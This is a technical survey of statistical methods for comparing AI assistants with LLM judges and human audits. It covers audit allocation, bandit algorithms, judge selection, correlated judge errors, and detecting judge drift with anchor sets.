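The table uses this formula for pass-or-fail scores and the illustrative prices of $0.01 for a judge's score and $0.20 for an audit.

| | Scored answers per candidate | Audits per candidate | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
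| Judge disagrees with reviewer on 9% of answers | 5,136 | 514 | $154 |
| Judge disagrees with reviewer on 20% of answers | 10,086 | 1,009 | $303 |
| No judge, reviewer scores everything | 1,086 | 1,086 | $217 |

A disagreement rate of 20% is not unusual. Zheng and colleagues found a similar rate between GPT-4 and human reviewers, though for pairwise verdicts. At that rate, using the judge avoids hardly any audits and raises the total cost. In general, at a constant audit probability, the correction reduces the number of audits needed only if the judge's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the true scores.

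For weak judges, Ao and colleagues suggest replacing F in the formula with a prediction fitted to earlier audits, such as a constant plus a fraction of the judge's score. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the prediction is fixed before the company decides whether to audit the current answer. If the judge is uninformative, the fitted fraction is close to zero, so the correction does little harm. With 20% disagreement, the best such prediction would reduce the number of audits needed from 1,009 to about 810.

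### Which answers to audit

Audits reduce the uncertainty most where the judge's errors are largest. For a fixed average audit rate, the best audit probability for each kind of answer is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, except where the floor or the upper limit of 1 applies. This is called Neyman allocation, after a rule for dividing a survey sample between groups.

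In the March 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues simulate two equally common kinds of case, on which the judge's error variances are 0.25 and 0.05. The audit rate should be proportional to the square root of the variance, so the first kind should be audited about 2.24 times as often. If 10% of all cases are audited, the rates are 13.8% for the first kind and 6.2% for the second. An algorithm that knew the variances saved 21.2% of the cost of uniform auditing. One that had to estimate them from its own audits saved only 7.8%, because it didn't know at first where the judge was unreliable.

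### PP-LUCB

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% error rate if the company fixes the number of answers in advance and checks the estimates once. If the company checks after every answer and stops as soon as A looks clearly better, the error rate rises above 5%, because each check is another chance for the interval to be wrong. PP-LUCB (Prediction-Powered Lower and Upper Confidence Bound), the selection algorithm of Ao and colleagues, therefore uses anytime-valid intervals, which are all correct at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ, however often the company checks.

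The algorithm works as follows:

1. It plays every candidate once and audits each answer with the floor probability.
2. It calculates each candidate's corrected average and an interval around it.
3. The candidate with the highest average becomes the leader. Among the others, the one whose interval reaches highest becomes the challenger.
4. If the lower end of the leader's interval is above the upper end of every other interval, the algorithm stops and names the leader.
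5. Otherwise it plays the leader and the challenger on new requests. After seeing each judge score, it chooses and records an audit probability no lower than the floor, then draws at random whether to audit. In iterations 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it also plays every candidate once more. It then returns to step 2.

All the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. When they are, the algorithm names the right candidate, because the leader's true score is at least the lower end of its interval, which is above the upper ends of all the others and therefore above their true scores. This proof doesn't assume any limit on the judge's bias. The extra plays in step 5 keep every interval shrinking, so the algorithm eventually stops if there is a single best candidate. If two candidates tie for first place, it may never stop.

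Each interval is the sum of two parts, one for the average judge score and one for the average correction. Half the error budget goes to each part, shared equally among the candidates. For the correction, the half-width after n plays is

√( 2U × ln(2 / (α × w)) ) / n,

where U is n / floor², rounded up to a power of two, α is the error budget for this part and w is the share of α reserved for that power of two. The shares add up to 1, which is how the interval can hold at all times without exceeding its budget.

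### The price of the guarantee

The formula depends on the floor but not on the size of the judge's actual errors. It allows for the worst case, in which corrections swing between −1/floor and +1/floor. With a floor of 0.1, the worst-case variance is 100 per answer, while the actual variance in the example is about 0.9.

With δ = 0.05 and an audit rate of 10% throughout, PP-LUCB would typically need about 8.7 million answers and 870,000 audits per candidate to separate A from B. If it audited every answer, the floor would be 1 and it would need only about 129,000 audits per candidate. Under these intervals, using the judge to save audits therefore increases the number the company needs. Auditing more often than the floor makes the estimates more accurate, but doesn't narrow the intervals or let PP-LUCB stop sooner.

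Ao and colleagues ran PP-LUCB 1,000 times on a simulated problem with four candidates, whose true scores were 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50. The judge gave the best candidate the lowest average score. None of the runs stopped within 2,000 rounds, and by then the intervals were still 11.1 wide on average, for scores between 0 and 1. The estimates were far more accurate than the intervals suggest. If the company had picked the leader after 100 rounds, it would have lost an average of 0.069 per answer compared with the best candidate, and after 2,000 rounds only 0.013. A company that doesn't need a formal certificate might reasonably pick the leader at that point.

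Narrower tests exist. Ao and colleagues also try one that works like a bet, in which every round is audited and the judge plays no part. To test whether A is better than B, the company sends each request to both and starts with a stake of 1. After each request, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (A's true score − B's true score),

where λ is a small fraction. If A is no better than B, the stake isn't expected to grow, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With two candidates and δ = 0.05, the company can drop B when that happens. Since it doesn't know the best λ, it splits the initial stake equally among twelve values, from 1/2 down to 1/4,096.

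For A and B, with pass-or-fail scores and independent mistakes, the stake would typically reach 20 after about 2,900 requests, a tiny fraction of what PP-LUCB needs, because the stake changes with the differences that actually occur. In 90,000 simulated runs with three candidates, 77,902 stopped within 20,000 rounds and all stopped within 1.5 million. One run made the wrong choice.

Human audits also take time. In the March version, Ao and colleagues let the algorithm keep running while audits are pending. For each pending audit, they widen the candidate's interval by 1/(floor × n), where n is the candidate's number of answers, because the result could shift the estimate by that much. With a floor of 0.1 and 5,000 answers, 50 pending audits add 0.1 to each side of the interval, more than twice A's lead.

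### Forty out of forty

The March version reports much more encouraging results than the test in which no run stopped. Ao and colleagues compared three combinations of model and prompt for prioritizing customer-support tickets. The algorithm audited 10% of the cases, ran for at most 200 rounds, and chose the best combination in all 40 runs. They describe this as a 90% reduction in audit cost, which follows directly from auditing one case in ten.

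The task was easy in several ways. The best combination led by 0.17, more than four times A's lead over B. All three were about equally accurate, and the differences came from a penalty for long outputs, which a company can calculate without a reviewer. The judge's prompt also contained the correct priority, so the judge already had the information that an audit is supposed to provide.

The stopping rule also can't have certified these choices if it used the paper's intervals. Under the March version's formula, with an audit rate of 10%, the interval would extend more than 3 to either side even for a candidate that received all 200 plays. The 40 correct choices are therefore evidence that the corrected averages ranked the candidates well in this task, but they don't test the guarantee.

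On MT-Bench, with six older models and the same limit of 200 rounds, the algorithm picked people's preferred model in 32% of 40 runs, compared with 17% for guessing. No run reached the stopping condition. Accuracy rose from 20% at an audit rate of 5% to 45% at 50%. The leading models were close together, as A and B are.

### One label for several candidates

The November version contains an experiment with much lower labelling costs, but it doesn't use PP-LUCB. Ao and colleagues observe that one human label can sometimes score several candidates. For example, if the task is to recognise what a bank customer wants, a reviewer who identifies the right category for a request has also marked every candidate's answer to it. At the prices above, scoring one answer from each of two candidates costs $0.42 with separate audits and $0.22 with one shared label.

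The test used 385 customer requests from BANKING77, a public dataset with 77 categories. The four candidates were two models with two prompts each, and their accuracies were 94.8%, 91.4%, 86.8% and 86.0%. All four answered every request before any label was revealed. The selection stopped once there was 95% confidence that no other candidate was more than one percentage point more accurate than the selected one on these requests.

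| How requests were chosen for labelling | Mean number of labels |
|---|---|
| At random from all 385 | 222 |
| At random from those on which the candidates disagreed | 28 |
| Adaptively | 24 |

The selection needed fewer labels mostly because all four candidates gave the same answer on 338 of the 385 requests. On those requests they were either all right or all wrong, so only labels for the other 47 could show which candidate was better. The adaptive method also grouped requests by the candidates' predictions and confidence, and chose the group most likely to settle an unresolved comparison between candidates. All the runs stopped with a candidate within the permitted distance of the best.

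The result applies only to those 385 requests. Sampling error would add more uncertainty for future ones. The result also assumes the published labels are correct. The automated scores were the candidates' own confidence ratings, so the experiment doesn't test whether audits can correct a judge that favours one candidate. A support company whose assistants write free text can't use the shortcut directly, because two written answers are almost never identical. It would first have to establish that the answers are equally good, which is what it wanted the reviewer to judge.

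Ao and colleagues ran a similar test with pairwise verdicts, where each label applies only to the two answers compared. They had a pool of 2,039 human judgments of the six MT-Bench models, and stopped once they found a model within 0.05 of the best average preference. Choosing the most useful comparison at each step took an average of 1,133 human judgments without the judge's scores and 1,087 with them, or 4% fewer. Neyman allocation also used the judge but needed 1,527, because it concentrates human reviews where the judge errs most, including on comparisons that no longer affect which model is best.

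All these methods treat the reviewer's verdict as the true score. Random mistakes by reviewers only add noise, but a preference that all of them share becomes part of the target. If reviewers like long answers as much as the judge does, the audits will show no verbosity bias, even if customers don't share that preference. Ao and colleagues leave correcting such preferences to future work.

### Stronger assumptions

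A company that knows more about its judge can use fewer audits. In one method proposed by Ao and colleagues, the company starts with a finite list of complete statistical descriptions of the candidates, the judge and the reviewer, one of which must be true. The algorithm chooses which candidates to try and what to audit so as to best distinguish between descriptions with different winners. It stops when all the descriptions that still fit the data well have the same winner.

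In a simulation with three descriptions and true scores of 0.60, 0.57 and 0.54, the method used an average of 373 labels and chose wrongly in 47 of 1,000 runs. However, it depends heavily on its list of descriptions. In a related example, the real probabilities of success differed by 0.025 from those in the listed descriptions, but every candidate's true score was unchanged. The algorithm then chose wrongly in 433 of 1,000 runs, although its permitted error rate was 5%.

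Multi-fidelity bandits make a milder assumption, usually that the cheap source is unbiased or that its bias can't exceed a known limit. Suppose the company knows that its judge is off by at most 0.08 on average for any assistant. With enough judge scores, it can conclude that A's true score is between 0.62 and 0.78 and B's is between 0.66 and 0.82. These ranges overlap, so it has to audit both. A third assistant with an average judge score of 0.50 can't have a true score above 0.58, so the company can drop it without an audit.

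Lu and colleagues extend this idea to a cheap source that improves with use, such as a judge that the company keeps calibrating. Their algorithm, TACC (Threshold-Based Adaptive Continuation Companion), calculates two upper bounds for each candidate. The first is the average judge score plus a margin for noise and the current limit on the bias. The second is the average audited score plus a margin for noise. TACC takes the smaller of the two for each candidate, then plays the candidate with the highest result.

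TACC then decides whether to ask the judge or the reviewer. It asks the judge until the margin for noise falls below a threshold. An ordinary multi-fidelity rule would then switch to the reviewer, but TACC first checks whether a few more judge queries would lower the limit on the bias enough to be worthwhile. If so, it continues with the judge. The extra queries cannot cost more in total than one audit, so at $0.01 per judge query and $0.20 per audit, there can be at most 20 of them per candidate.

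The company has to know in advance how the limit falls with use, and a limit that is too small can permanently rule out the better model. Suppose the judge underrates A by 0.08, so that A averages 0.62, but the company has set the limit at 0.03. A's upper bound then approaches 0.65, below B's true score of 0.66. Because TACC uses the lower of the two bounds, even audits that put A at 0.70 can't raise it. Overrating B by more than the limit is less serious, because B's audits eventually pull its upper bound down to 0.66.

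If a judge's model and prompt stay the same, the limit doesn't fall with use. The check therefore always fails, and TACC turns to the reviewer as soon as an ordinary multi-fidelity rule would.

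## Can the choice of judge itself be learned online?

If the support company treats its judges as the candidates in a bandit problem, the algorithm needs a score for each judge it tries, but a verdict doesn't include a measure of its own quality. The average score a judge gives can't be used for this, because an algorithm that maximised it would end up choosing the most lenient judge.

Comparing the judges with each other also isn't enough to tell which is right. Suppose judge 1 prefers assistant B and judge 2 prefers assistant A. A careful reviewer might agree with either judge, and the judges' verdicts would be the same in both cases, so the impossibility result of Ao and colleagues applies to judges too.

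Researchers have tried four kinds of feedback about judges: the training loss of a model that learns from the judge, task results, human labels, and agreement with other judges. Only task results and human labels depend on anything outside the models.

### Feedback from the training loss

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, choose among reward models, which score a language model's answers so that the model can learn from the scores. They suggest that the same method could choose among judges. In the main experiments, they train Llama 3 8B with a pool of four reward models. Each step uses a batch of 16 prompts:

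1. The algorithm averages the language model's internal representations of the prompts. From this average it predicts a bandit reward for each reward model, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the reward model with the highest sum.
2. The language model writes 30 answers to each prompt, and the chosen reward model scores them.
3. The algorithm draws ten pairs of answers per prompt and labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one.
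4. The language model trains on these pairs.
5. The algorithm rescales the negative training loss to lie between 0 and 1, and uses it as the bandit reward for the chosen reward model.

For general instructions, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(β × (r₁ − r₂)),

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The term r₁ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the answer labelled better, and r₂ is the same for the other answer. The loss is 0.69 if training has raised both equally. It falls to 0.13 once β × (r₁ − r₂) reaches 2.

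On three tests of reasoning and knowledge, the resulting model averaged 76.3% correct answers. Using only the best of the four reward models gave 75.1%, and averaging the scores of all four gave 73.7%. The algorithm's choices also looked sensible, since on mathematics prompts it used a reward model with strong reasoning results about half the time, although it had no access to those results.

However, the loss measures how easily the language model learns the reward model's preferences, whether or not they are right. Suppose one reward model always prefers the longer answer and another prefers the factually correct one. Length is easy to learn, so the loss falls quickly with the first reward model. Correctness is harder to learn when right and wrong answers look alike, so the algorithm would favour the reward model that prefers longer answers.

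For reasoning tasks, Nguyen and colleagues add a second term to the loss. This term is lower when the language model already assigns high probability to the winning answers, which gives an advantage to reward models that prefer such answers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the algorithm could wrongly favour a reward model built on the same model that writes the answers.

They also tried a bandit reward based on ground truth, the accuracy of the answers labelled better minus the accuracy of the others. The average result fell from 76.3% to 73.9%. One possible reason is that this difference is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, so it often gives no information about the reward model. The loss may well be the better guide to which reward model helps training at a given moment. But a low loss doesn't show which judge ranks the company's assistants correctly, which is what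 the company wants to know.

Random errors are less of a problem than consistent bias. When Nguyen and colleagues added noise to the reward models' scores, accuracy fell by 0.55 points with their method and by 1.6 points when they used the reward models in turn. Noise makes the labels inconsistent and harder to learn, so it can be detected from the loss, but a consistent bias can't. Nguyen and colleagues assume that, for every prompt, at least one reward model correlates positively with human judgment, but this doesn't ensure that the algorithm will choose it.

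### Feedback from the task

In *ORSO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) choose among reward functions for training simulated robots. In some tasks, a robot succeeds so rarely at first that it can hardly learn from success alone. Programmers therefore add a shaping reward for intermediate steps, but this reward can mislead the robot. For example, a robot that has to find an exit may earn points for avoiding obstacles and never get out.

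ORSO starts with a set of reward functions written by GPT-4, usually 4, 8 or 16 of them, and keeps a separate policy for each. In each round, a selection algorithm picks a reward function. ORSO trains the corresponding policy for about 1% of a standard training run, then measures how well it does the actual task. The selection algorithm receives only this measurement, so a reward function gains no advantage by giving high rewards. The theory uses D3RB, the regret-balancing algorithm that doubles its coefficient estimates, as the selection algorithm.

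Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each reward function in the pool causes regret of at most order d√n, up to logarithms. Here n is the number of times D3RB has played the best reward function, and d is the regret coefficient of that function's policy at that point. For K reward functions, total regret is at most of order K × d√T, without the d² that appears in D3RB's general bound.

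The proof assumes that one reward function has a higher total task reward than every other after any equal number of plays, and that its average task reward keeps rising. This excludes the case where a reward function starts behind and later overtakes the leader, which Zhang and colleagues use to explain why greedy selection fails. D3RB's general bound, which includes the d², still applies in that case.

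On six control tasks, ORSO achieved 56% more task reward at the largest budget than a strategy that fully trained each reward function. It also needed up to eight times less computing to match reward functions designed by experts. D3RB was the best selection algorithm on average. On a walking task with 48 or 96 reward functions, D3RB consistently found a good one, while greedier methods, including an upper-confidence-bound rule, didn't beat the experts' design on average.

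The guarantee is meaningful because the simulator measures success directly, so the regret is in terms of the outcome the researchers care about. If D3RB had received the reward functions' own scores, the same theorem would have bounded regret only in terms of scores that GPT-4 had defined.

The support company could copy this method by training one assistant on each judge's scores and then measuring how many of each assistant's customers have to contact the company again. A judge that overrates long answers would lose if those answers left more customers without a solution. This would be expensive, and it would test the judges as sources of training data without directly showing which of them is right about A and B.

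Zhang and colleagues list the need for a predefined task measure as a key limitation, since some goals, such as a "nice" gait for a walking robot, are hard to measure. Among other options, they suggest having a vision-language model evaluate the result. That would put a judge, and any bias it has, back into the feedback.

### Feedback from human labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, use human labels to predict which judges to trust on each answer. Their system, Jury-on-Demand, has a pool of ten judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It works as follows:

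1. On answers that people have already scored, it marks a judge's score as reliable if it lies within a set tolerance of the human score.
2. For each judge, it trains a classifier that predicts the probability of a reliable score from features of the text, such as length, readability and topic.
3. For a new answer, it picks the K judges with the highest predicted probabilities and averages their scores, using those probabilities as weights.

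For example, suppose K is 3, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the judges' scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The final score is (0.72 + 0.36 + 0.20) / 1.8, or about 0.71, compared with a plain average of 0.67.

Li and colleagues tested the system on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The table shows the results for groundedness, meaning whether the documents support the answer.

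| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |
| Fixed weights fitted to human labels | 0.65 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of 0.02 over ten random splits. Fixed weights gain 0.07 over the plain average, so choosing judges separately for each answer adds only 0.03. Jury-on-Demand also had the highest average in the other five combinations of task and quality, though its lead was sometimes tiny. On one dataset it scored 0.44 for completeness, compared with 0.43 for the best single judge.

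Choosing a judge for each answer helps because judges fail on different texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as two stronger judges on short answers, but it often gave the top score to long answers with unsupported claims, and the system rarely picked it for those. But the system does poorly when every judge does, and its accuracy fell as answers became longer and more complex. What it had learned also transferred only partly to new subject areas.

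The definition of reliability is a weakness when a company compares two assistants. With a tolerance of 0.1, a judge that always scores assistant B 0.08 too high would count as reliable every time. A judge can agree better with people over a whole dataset and still have this bias because, as Landesberg found, much of that agreement can come from recognising which requests are easy.

A far more accurate judge can be the wrong choice. Suppose, as in the running example, that judge 1 makes no mistakes on A's answers but wrongly passes 8 of every 100 answers from B, so it is right on 96% of answers overall. Judge 2 reverses 20% of its verdicts at random for both assistants, so it is right on 80%.

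| | Share of verdicts that are right | A's average | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 96% | 0.70 | 0.74 | B |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 0.62 | 0.596 | A |

An algorithm that rewards accuracy would choose judge 1, which would choose the worse assistant. To avoid this, the company has to compare each judge's average error on A with its average error on B.

Jury-on-Demand doesn't learn online, because Li and colleagues train its classifiers once, on existing labels. An online version could update the classifiers after each audit. It would need less exploration than an ordinary bandit, because one human label can test every judge that scored the same answer. At the earlier prices, testing ten judges on one audited answer costs $0.30, compared with $2.10 for ten separate audits.

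### Feedback from agreement

To save on labels, the company could reward each judge for agreeing with the majority. This works if the judges make mistakes on different answers, because the majority is then usually right, but it fails if they make the same mistakes.

Suppose three judges evaluate the same 100 answers. All three are right on 80. On the other 20, the answers' confident tone misleads two judges, while the third is right.

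| | Right verdicts | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 80 | 100 |
| Second judge | 80 | 100 |
| Third judge | 100 | 80 |

A bandit algorithm that rewards agreement would drop the third judge, even though it is the only one that is always right. The remaining two would then agree on everything, so dropping the third judge would look like an improvement.

Real judges share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One test, MNLI, asks whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this to a number of independent votes with the formula that Zhang and Martinez apply to repeated verdicts from one judge:

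9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these items are ambiguous, and the majority label may reflect only a slim majority of the 100 people. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

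Kohli also tried weighted votes on MNLI and three other tests. SNLI is the same task as MNLI with different texts, AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and RewardBench asks which of two answers is better. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the judges' pattern of agreement, without human labels. The accuracy-weighted vote sets its weights using the correct labels. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

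| Test | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Accuracy-weighted vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. On MNLI, learning from agreement made the panel worse. Removing one judge improved the MNLI result in six of nine cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

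### Judges from the same family

A panel can also favour a candidate because some of its judges belong to the candidate's model family. *Who Judges Matters* measures this with 9,312 pairwise verdicts by judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. No judge evaluated its own answers.

The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflects the quality of the answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge has a bias of 16.0 points and the Yi judge has none, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the pool and Yi's were the weakest.

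A better comparison holds the candidate fixed and changes the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and it averaged 6.7 across the four families. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the effect. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and accounting for this cut the measured effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

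In the running example, B should win 48% of its comparisons with A. If a judge from B's family adds 6.7 points to B's win rate and is otherwise correct, B wins 54.7%. On a panel of five whose other members are unbiased, averaging reduces this bias to 1.3 points, so B wins 49.3% and A stays ahead. With two judges from B's family, B wins 50.7%. In the experiment, a panel with one judge from one candidate's family gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference may not explain all of these differences, because the judges were also very sensitive to the order of the answers.

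Balancing a panel across model families does little to reduce shared mistakes. Kohli found an average error correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel.

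### One judge or several?

A plain panel did worse than the best single judge in three of Kohli's four tests and in Li and colleagues' groundedness test. But a company without labels can't identify the best judge, so it should compare the panel with a judge picked at random. On MNLI, the panel is the better choice by that comparison, because the nine judges averaged 67.5% and their majority vote reached 72.0%.

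The same applies to bias. Suppose A's true lead over B is 0.04, and three judges are biased towards B by 0.08, 0.02 and −0.04. Their average bias is 0.02, so averaging their scores gives the right winner, while picking one judge at random gives the wrong winner one time in three. If all three are biased towards B by 0.05, every judge and every weighted average gives the wrong winner.

When labels are available, it makes sense to pick one judge if the same judge is best throughout, or to weight the judges separately for each answer if their strengths differ. This may explain why weights helped Li and colleagues more than Kohli, who kept each judge's weight fixed across items. Their tasks also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

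Finding the best judge can take hundreds of labelled answers. Suppose two judges are right on 85% and 80% of answers. By the formula used earlier for two assistants, telling them apart with 95% confidence takes about 690 labelled answers if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, it takes only about 420, because shared errors cancel in the comparison. Correlated errors therefore make it easier to choose one judge, although they make a panel less useful.

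The company can avoid much of the risk by using the same audits to correct the scores. Corrected scores are right on average whichever judge it uses, as long as it uses only earlier audits to pick the judge for each answer. If it picks a poor judge, it needs more audits, but the result isn't biased towards B.

Accuracy is now a sensible basis for choosing a judge. At the earlier audit rate of 10%, estimating the difference between A and B with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 290 audits per assistant with judge 1, which favours B but is right on 96% of answers. It takes about 1,010 with judge 2, which ranks the assistants correctly even without audits.

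## How can a change in the judge be told from a change in the candidates?

A judge can change during a run. The provider may replace the model behind a name without announcing it, or someone at the company may edit the scoring prompt. Even if the new judge adds the same amount to every score, the change can reverse the order of two candidates, because the algorithm rarely gives both the same mix of old and new scores.

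Suppose the old judge scores both assistants correctly and the new judge adds 0.07 to every score. Most of A's requests came before the change, and most of B's came after it.

| | Scores from the old judge | Scores from the new judge | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 900, averaging 0.70 | 100, averaging 0.77 | 0.707 |
| Assistant B | 100, averaging 0.66 | 900, averaging 0.73 | 0.723 |

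The change raises A's average by 0.007 and B's by 0.063. B therefore gains 0.056 on A, which is more than A's true lead of 0.04.

Keeping each assistant's share of requests constant throughout an experiment avoids this problem, because both averages then contain the same mix of old and new scores. Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, point out that bandit algorithms don't do this when they move requests towards the current leader. Qin and Russo therefore control for the period in which each score was taken. In the example, A leads by 0.04 among the old scores and by 0.04 among the new ones, so the average of the two comparisons is correct. However, its variance is about 2.8 times as high as with an even split, because in each period one of the assistants has only 100 scores.

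This works if the company knows when the judge changed. Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits*, don't need to know, because their algorithm chooses at random with recorded probabilities. If it picks B with probability p, it can multiply the score by 1 − p when B answers and by −p when A answers. The expected result is

p(1 − p) × [(0.66 + f) − (0.70 + f)] = −0.04 × p(1 − p),

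where f is whatever the judge adds in that round. The coin toss that Kirschner and Krause use is the special case p = ½. Regret is of order d√T for d features, even if f changes in every round. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also show that any algorithm without random choices, such as an upper-confidence-bound rule, can have a regret of at least T/2 in this setting.

Neither method removes a change that favours only one assistant.

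### Bandits for changing rewards

Some bandit algorithms are designed for candidates that themselves change. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that repeatedly tests whether the mean of a candidate's scores changed at some point. When it detects a change, it discards the old scores, either for every candidate (a global restart) or only for the one whose scores changed (a local restart).

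In this model, a rise in A's average from 0.70 to 0.77 counts as a change in A, whatever caused it. A global restart at least treats both assistants alike, but a local restart can lead the algorithm to prefer the worse one. Suppose a new, stricter judge takes 0.07 off every score. If A gets most of the requests, the algorithm detects the change in A's scores first and discards only A's old scores. A's average is now 0.63, while B still has its old average of 0.66. The algorithm then prefers B until it has collected enough of B's new scores, which average 0.59, to detect that they have fallen too.

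Sliding windows and discounting need no test for change because they continually drop or down-weight old scores. They recover automatically when the judge changes, but they always have less data for telling close candidates apart.

*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) tracks the gaps between candidates instead of each candidate's average. A candidate counts as unsafe once it has fallen behind by a total of at least √(K × n) over some stretch of n rounds, where K is the number of candidates, and the algorithm restarts only when no safe candidate remains. If there are two candidates and A leads B by 0.04 per round, B would become unsafe after 1,250 rounds, while A would stay safe however lenient the judge became towards both. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) likewise proves a regret bound that depends on how often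 the best candidate changes, and a shift shared by all candidates doesn't affect that number.

But if the new judge adds 0.08 to B alone, B leads by 0.04 in judge scores. After about 1,250 rounds A becomes unsafe too, and the algorithm restarts and moves to B. It would do the same if B's answers had really improved by 0.08, because the live scores would be the same. The company therefore needs a measurement that the assistants can't affect.

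### Betting on the anchors

An anchor set provides this measurement. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, considers a company that monitors one product with two judges. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and the monitor raises an alarm when quality seems to fall. To find out whether the strong judge caused the alarm, Li adds a second monitor:

1. Before the run, people score a fixed set of items. These anchors and their labels never change.
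2. At regular intervals, such as once every five live items, the monitor draws an anchor at random and has the current judge score it.
3. It calculates the gap, g = (judge score − human label + 1) / 2. A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the human agree.
4. It compares g with a baseline g₀, which is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors.
5. It bets that the judge has become more lenient. A stake starts at 1, and each anchor score multiplies it by 1 + λ(g − g₀), where λ is the size of the bet. Another stake uses g₀ − g and bets on a stricter judge. The monitor sets λ from earlier anchor scores only, with a limit that keeps the stake from becoming negative.
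6. It raises an alarm when any stake reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of qualities the judge scores and α is the permitted probability of a false alarm.

For example, a judge that overrates the anchors by 0.08 on average has a baseline of 0.54. With λ = 1.5, a gap of 0.60 multiplies the lenient-judge stake by 1.09 and a gap of 0.50 multiplies it by 0.94. If a new judge adds 0.07 to every score, the average gap rises to 0.575, so the stake tends to grow.

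How fast the stake grows depends on how much the gaps between judge and human scores vary. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25. With five qualities and α = 0.1, the stake has to reach 100. By a rough calculation that assumes a well-chosen λ, this takes about 130 anchor scores, or 640 live items if one in five is an anchor. Detecting a shift half as large takes about 480 anchor scores, or 2,400 live items.

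If the judge hasn't changed, the average gap equals the baseline. Each stake then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, as in the betting test of Ao and colleagues. There are ten stakes, two for each of five qualities, so the probability of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs.

A worse assistant or a run of harder requests changes the live scores but not the anchors, their labels or the judge. The probability of wrongly attributing the change to the judge is then still at most α.

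The guarantee requires an exact baseline. Li calculates it from stored scores and treats it as free of error, which is right only if the judge always gives the same item the same score. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that judges can change their verdicts between runs even when their version is fixed, and that the share of items affected differs about 40-fold between judges. If the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, scoring each of 200 anchors once gives a baseline that is typically off by 0.014. Under the same assumptions as before, this error would cause a false alarm from the monitor after about 2,900 anchor scores. The company can reduce the error by having the judge score each anchor several times before the run.

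### The guard window

A changed judge distorts the live scores too, so both monitors may raise an alarm. Li uses a guard window of W items to assign the cause. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within W items after the live monitor does, Li attributes the change to the judge. If W items pass after the live alarm without an anchor alarm, Li attributes the change to the system.

Suppose W is 300 and the live monitor raises an alarm at item 700. The company then waits until item 1,000 before it blames the product. A wider window makes this wait longer, but it can't raise the rate of wrongly blaming the judge above α, because the limit on false alarms from the anchors applies to the whole run.

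When both the judge and the system have changed, the verdict is "judge" by design, because a changed judge makes the live alarm unreliable. A verdict of "system" can mean a change in the requests or in the product. If A's and B's scores fall by a similar amount while the anchors show no change, harder requests are a more likely cause than two assistants getting worse at once.

### Tests on two datasets

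Li tested the method on answers from HelpSteer2, which people had rated on five qualities, and on summaries from the TL;DR dataset, which they had rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and each condition had 60 runs. The permitted false-alarm probability was 10% for each monitor.

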